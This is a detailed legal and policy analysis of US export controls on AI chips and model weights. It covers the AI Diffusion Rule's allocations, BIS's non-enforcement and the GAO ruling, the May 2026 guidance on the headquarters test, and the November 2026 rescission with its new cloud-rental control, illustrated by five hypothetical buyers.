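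The manufacturing exception let private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries receive chips to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models. It replaced the temporary general license from the earlier rules. BIS also widened the existing exception for chips not meant for data centers, so that a shop in Brazil, for example, could keep importing gaming cards.

Any other order needed a license or a validated end user. BIS set an allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 to 2027 for each country other than Macau that was neither trusted nor in D:5. It would presume approval of license applications up to that amount and refuse those beyond it. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States satisfactory security assurances. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it harder to reserve part of an allocation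 speculatively.

Validated data centers did not use up the country's allocation. BIS split the 2024 program into two kinds:

- A universal validated end user, with headquarters in a trusted country, could build data centers almost anywhere on one authorization. It could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the trusted countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep half at home.
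- A national validated end user could come from any country outside D:5 and Macau. Its limit in each country rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000.

Under the rule, an American cloud company with a million H100s could put up to 250,000 outside the trusted countries, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia. BIS set the national limits to stay about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected frontier developers to need.

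### A control on model weights

The earlier chip rules had no equivalent of ECCN 4E091, which covers the weights of an AI model (the numerical values it learns in training) if the training took 10²⁶ operations or more. Executive Order 14110 had set the same threshold in 2023 for reporting to the government, but nobody had needed an export license for weights on that basis.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that stolen model weights could be copied and sent anywhere, so the harm from a single theft could be permanent. It therefore required a license worldwide and presumed denial for companies from outside the trusted countries. Companies from trusted countries could store weights at secure sites elsewhere, except in Macau and the D:5 countries. A new foreign direct product rule covered weights that foreign laboratories produced on controlled chips.

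BIS exempted models whose developers publish the weights, and closed models less capable than the best published one, since nobody would gain by stealing them. Companies could also fine-tune a published model within limits without bringing it under the control. Customers abroad could keep using controlled models over the internet.

### Five buyers under three rules

Suppose five companies each want to buy H100s for a data center. One is in Shanghai, and another is its subsidiary in Singapore. The other three are in the UAE, Malaysia and the United Kingdom, and have no foreign parent. None is on a restricted list or has used its small-order limit that year, and Nvidia ships to each of them directly. The H100 exceeded the limits in all three rules.

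An order of 1,000 chips totals 15.8 million TPP, within the small-order limit of 26.9 million, but an order of 2,000 totals 31.7 million and exceeds it. Order size did not matter under the 2022 or 2023 controls.

| Buyer | 2022 | 2023 | January 2025: 1,000 chips | January 2025: 2,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
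| Its Singapore subsidiary | No license | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| UAE company | No license | License, presumption of approval | No license (small order), but see below | License, approval within allocation |
| Malaysian company | No license | No license | No license (small order) | License, approval within allocation |
| UK company | No license | No license | No license (trusted country) | No license (trusted country) |

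The AI Diffusion Rule changed nothing in practice for the two Chinese-owned buyers. It mattered most to the Malaysian company, which until then could have freely bought any number of chips. The larger order would use 4 percent of Malaysia's allocation, so BIS could approve 24 like it before the country reached its limit. Since the small-order limit resets each January, the company could also buy 1,000 chips in December and 1,000 a month later without a license.

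The UAE result is less certain. The small-order exception excludes only Macau, D:5 countries and companies from those places, and Covington lists it as available for the whole middle group of countries. But § 740.2, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, lists the only exceptions that exporters may use to send these chips to D:1 and D:4 countries, and the small-order exception was not among them as of December 2025. Read literally, § 740.2 would require the UAE company to get a license even for 1,000 chips. This looks like a drafting mistake, since BIS described the exception as open to every country outside D:5 and Macau. If so, the "worldwide" rule made small purchases easier for the UAE than they had been under the 2023 list.

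### The case for a worldwide default

BIS began from the fact that controlled chips were reaching China through other countries. It cited public reports of Chinese companies buying them through subsidiaries in places where the destination control did not apply. But the headquarters test had covered such subsidiaries since 2023, so these reports could equally support better enforcement of the existing rule. The best answer to this objection is that the test depends on the exporter knowing who owns the buyer, which front companies are set up to hide. Under a worldwide requirement, the exporter has to apply for a license whoever the buyer appears to be, and BIS can check the application against intelligence that a chip distributor doesn't have.

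That answer does not work well for small orders. A front company willing to lie could sign the certification and order 200 H100s. The exporter has to notify BIS in advance only if a shipment reaches 3.2 million TPP, or about 202 H100s. For smaller shipments, the exporter can send BIS the buyer's certification up to 30 days after the chips have left. Several such companies could collect enough chips for a useful cluster before BIS reviewed any of the certifications.

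Nvidia objected that the rule would restrict technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The objection was mostly wrong because the rule made an exception for chips not meant for data centers.

BIS had based its earlier rules on the harm that even a few advanced chips could do in the wrong hands. It now argued that large clusters of chips were a risk in other countries too, because developers need them to train the most advanced models. In its view, some risk of theft or diversion remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

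Critics thought this would make the United States lose its customers. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* objected that about 150 countries would face an artificial scarcity of American chips, while a few American companies decided where many of those chips went. Experts in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash* likewise warned of damage to US competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries unsure of their supply would turn to China. The administration also wanted American technology to underpin AI use around the world, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

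BIS replied that the allocations left room for any model short of the frontier. The numbers support this, at least for 2025. If one company had a country's entire allocation of 49,900 H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Few of the 150 countries had plans on that scale. The limit constrained the few that did, such as the UAE, and it would have become tighter as frontier clusters grew, because BIS had fixed it through 2027. Chinese factories could not meet domestic demand for AI chips in early 2025, so losing customers to them was more a worry for later years.

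BIS also saw the limits as an incentive. A company that wanted more chips could accept the security conditions and become a validated end user, and a government could offer assurances in return for a larger allocation. By 2027, a single national validated end user could have more than six times the standard allocation of the country it was in.

The European Commission objected to how the rule treated allies. Only 10 of the EU's 27 member states were on the trusted list, and two commissioners said publicly that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland was left out even though BIS already listed it in Country Group A:5. The rule also restricted trade within the EU's single market, since a German company that bought chips under the trusted-country exception had to promise not to pass them to a Polish company without BIS's permission.

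A Polish data center could still apply for validated status, and Poland could negotiate for a doubled allocation, but both would have been asking for something that Polish buyers could get in 2024 without conditions. The conditions were demanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security standard for cloud services. Unlike most foreign applicants, large American cloud companies already had experience with it.

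The incentive also depended on BIS processing applications quickly, and it later fell behind on those from chip designers under the foundry rule.

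## Which controls survived non-enforcement and rescission

The AI Diffusion Rule was part of the EAR for 22 months, but after four months BIS publicly said that it would not enforce the rule. For the remaining 18 months, an exporter who read the regulations could reach a different conclusion about a shipment than one who read BIS's announcements.

### Four dates

| Date | Event | Position of an exporter |
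|---|---|---|
| January 13, 2025 | The rule takes effect | The EAR contain the new text, but most of it does not bind exporters yet |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule | The text stays the same |
| May 15, 2025 | General compliance date | The text requires compliance, but BIS does not enforce it |
| November 19, 2026 | BIS rescinds the rule | The November 2026 rule replaces most of the text |

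The announcement came two days before the general compliance date, so in practice exporters never had to follow the worldwide requirement, except those covered by the earlier foundry deadline. Some other provisions were not due until January 2026, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

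BIS made the announcement in a press release, which cannot amend a regulation. It wrote in one version that the Commerce Department had "announced" a rescission and in another that the department had "initiated" one. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. In February 2026 BIS sent a draft final rule to the White House budget office for review, but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The government's regulatory agenda had listed BIS's plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule.

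In response to a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided on May 12, 2026 that Commerce's non-enforcement policy was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Commerce had argued that its press release only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO contrasted the policy with an Education Department decision to delay penalties for student borrowers who missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and accrued interest, whereas Commerce had set aside a whole regulation for everyone it covered.

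The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. But Rosenbaum and Levitt expected GAO's decision to have little practical effect, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything (*BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026). A company that shipped 2,000 H100s to Brazil without a license in late 2025 was relying on BIS's statement that it would not enforce the rule, since the EAR still required a license.

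### How the headquarters test came into doubt

The more serious problem was with the headquarters test, a control BIS had meant to keep. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved .a chips from that test, in § 744.23, to the worldwide requirement in § 742.6, which covered all buyers, including Chinese-owned ones. The move left no gap as long as BIS planned to enforce § 742.6.

Suppose that in June 2025 a distributor wanted to sell servers containing H100s, which are .a chips, to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Section 744.23 no longer covered .a chips. Section 742.6 did, but BIS had said it would not enforce the rule that had added the worldwide license requirement to that section. The distributor's lawyer could therefore argue that the sale no longer needed a license in practice. A sale of less powerful .b chips would still have needed one, because BIS had left those chips in § 744.23.

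BIS is very unlikely to have intended to control only the weaker chips. The literal reading would also mean that BIS had stopped enforcing the license requirement for .a chips going to China, which was in the same paragraph of § 742.6, and hardly anyone thought that. *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, Bloomberg) reports a wide understanding that BIS would keep enforcing the controls on the 45 countries that had faced them since 2023. Exporters were thus already reading an unwritten exception for older controls into the May 2025 announcement. They disagreed about whether that exception also covered Chinese-owned buyers in other countries, which BIS had not addressed.

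### The guidance of May 31, 2026

Issued more than a year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters still need a license to send .a chips to a company outside China if the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reasoned that this requirement predates the AI Diffusion Rule, which had only moved it. On this view, the non-enforcement policy covered only what the rule had added.

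The guidance also addressed data centers that might already have such chips. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids companies from, among other things, using or servicing an item they know was exported unlawfully. Read strictly, that could have forced operators to switch off their servers. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators" to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing chips, but it did not define the term. It also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which fits its view that the requirement had applied all along.

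On June 17 the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance covers products in the related .z entries as well as items classified directly under 3A090.a and 4A090.a. Buyers usually get AI chips inside servers. Without the clarification, a distributor could have argued that the guidance covered the chip but not the server.

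### Two readings of the legal basis

Law firms agree that exporters should apply for licenses but explain the requirement differently. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* locates it in § 742.6, which BIS cites. Baker McKenzie describes a "snapback" in which the 2023 end-user control in effect returned when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

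The two readings lead to different results when an exporter does not know who owns its customer. The 2023 control applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent, a condition that Section 742.6 does not contain. Hogan Lovells therefore warns of strict liability, meaning BIS could penalize an exporter that checked carefully but missed a Chinese parent hidden behind several holding companies.

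The text of the guidance favors Hogan Lovells's account, since BIS says that the requirement continues "under § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)". But BIS's reasoning fits Baker McKenzie's account better. The requirement that predates the AI Diffusion Rule included the knowledge condition, so its age alone cannot justify enforcing a version without that condition.

Baker McKenzie also raises an older ambiguity about whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. The guidance refers to "an ultimate parent company" in one place and "ultimate parent companies" in another. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese firm and a Malaysian firm would be a hard case.

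### The dispute among officials

Administration officials disagreed about whether the requirement had stayed in force. According to Hawkins, at least some believed that BIS's May 2025 decisions had made sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad legal until the guidance came out. A BIS official told her that the loophole had never existed and that any company that had shipped without a license had broken the law.

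An anonymous memo dated May 29, "The floodgates have quietly opened", had set off the argument. People outside the administration wrote it, and it spread quickly through the government. The memo alleged, without offering evidence, that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a written opinion confirming that the company needed no license for such sales. The BIS official called the claim false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in some other written form, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

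Nobody has established publicly that such sales took place. Some companies had kept applying for licenses, for example to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. Nvidia and AMD also faced separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere, so the supposed loophole mattered mainly for server makers that use their chips. A spokesperson for Nvidia told Hawkins that Nvidia's partners had acted throughout as though there were no loophole.

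Reports differ on how long the uncertainty lasted. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) gives 18 months, but the period from May 13, 2025 to May 31, 2026 is about twelve and a half months. The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* calls the potential loophole "year-old", which is about right.

The memo described a second gap, in chip manufacturing. Saif Khan, who had worked on both the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified the foundry rule without rescinding it. The foundry presumption relied on the worldwide license requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing. If Khan was right, TSMC could have made advanced chips for a Chinese company and delivered them somewhere outside the 45 countries. BIS denied this too, but the May guidance did not directly address it.

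BIS's account of its own policy seems more plausible, because the alternative would have been odd. It is less clear whether BIS could have punished a company for relying on the other reading. BIS had publicly said it would not enforce the only rule whose wording covered the sale, and officials in the same government had read the announcement as the company did.

### Which applications BIS would approve

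The guidance concerned when an exporter needs a license. BIS had already changed how it reviews some license applications in January 2026, when it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter must meet conditions that include independent testing in the United States. The H100 is within both limits. Exporting it to a company in Shanghai still required a license, but BIS would no longer presume denial if the exporter met the conditions.

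### What the November 2026 rule removed, restored and kept

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in a rule cited in Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

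BIS now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI", to follow Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Under the new label, BIS can still control a chip that cannot run a superintelligent system.

The rule removed the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights. A developer therefore no longer needs a license under that entry to send a closed model's weights abroad.

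The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored the earlier requirement for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in place of the worldwide one. The headquarters test also continues, and BIS describes it in the new rule as an existing requirement that it is now building on.

Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule: the manufacturing exception, now called License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. The second is probably more important. A Taiwanese-made H100 shipped from Taipei to Osaka for use in Japan does not need a license because of its destination, but it is still subject to the EAR, so BIS can restrict what happens to it later. If BIS had returned to the 2023 wording, it would have lacked jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips in the places where it was adding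 controls.

### Five more countries

The November 2026 rule added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. None of these countries was on the 2023 list. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transaction. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same servers. BIS presumably trusts American companies more, or can at least penalize them more easily. The exemption also gives them a commercial advantage, much as the AI Diffusion Rule's easier terms for large cloud companies did.

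BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The headquarters test had never stopped Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. BIS had also held since January 2009 that providing computing capacity through a cloud service is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In BIS's view, a foreign customer who runs software on a remote server receives no export, as long as the customer cannot download the software or obtain controlled technology.

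In the new rule, BIS added § 744.24, an end-use control on the chips themselves, rather than declaring renting to be an export. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concludes that the older position survives in a much narrower form. A data center inside the United States appears to be unaffected, since its chips are never exported.

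The limit is a total of 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s, across linked data centers, which are sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by splitting one cluster across several buildings. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, and expects the counting method to draw comments.

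The control continues to apply after delivery. If a data center operator in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a license for that change of use, even if it was not a party to the original export. Building the chips into a foreign product does not avoid the control, because the EAR's usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

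BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that an online store uses to suggest products. The exemption may be hard to enforce because a cloud operator can see how many chips a customer is using but may not know whether the customer is ranking videos or training a language model.

Operators that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a license within 90 days (by February 17, 2027) to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects with Chinese customers were lawful. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension" of the old ones. An operator that had relied on the 2009 opinion could fairly reply that BIS had told the industry the opposite for years. But operators had some warning, because BIS issued a policy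 statement on May 13, 2025 about controls that might apply to chips used to train AI models. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

### The five buyers under the present rules

The same five companies still want H100s for their data centers. Order size no longer affects the destination controls, so a single column covers both 1,000 and 2,000 chips.

| Buyer | May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | Since November 19, 2026 |
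|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company | License; case-by-case review from January 2026 | License, case-by-case review |
| Its Singapore subsidiary | License, though disputed until May 31, 2026 | License |
| UAE company | License, by general understanding | License |
| Malaysian company | No license | License |
| UK company | No license | No license, unless it will rent too much to Chinese customers |

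The Singapore subsidiary now needs a license both because its parent is Chinese and because of its location. The January 2026 policy covers chips going to China and Macau, so the presumption of denial probably still applies to the subsidiary. If so, the parent has a better chance of getting H100s in Shanghai than in Singapore.

The May 2026 guidance is somewhat unclear about whether the non-enforcement policy covered the UAE company. One sentence limits the policy to buyers without a headquarters in China or another D:5 country, and Baker McKenzie's summary would accordingly extend it to any destination outside D:5 and Macau, including the UAE, which is in D:4. But BIS says elsewhere in the guidance that it had declined to enforce only the AI Diffusion Rule's "new" requirements, and exports to the UAE had needed a license since 2023. The restored country list resolves the question.

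The Malaysian company now needs a license for any number of H100s, so it is worse off than it would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule, at least for a small order. It would no longer need the license if an American company acquired it.

The UK company and a Polish company can again buy any number of chips without the certification that the AI Diffusion Rule required. But neither can rent more than 757 of its H100s to Chinese companies without a license, except for recommender systems.
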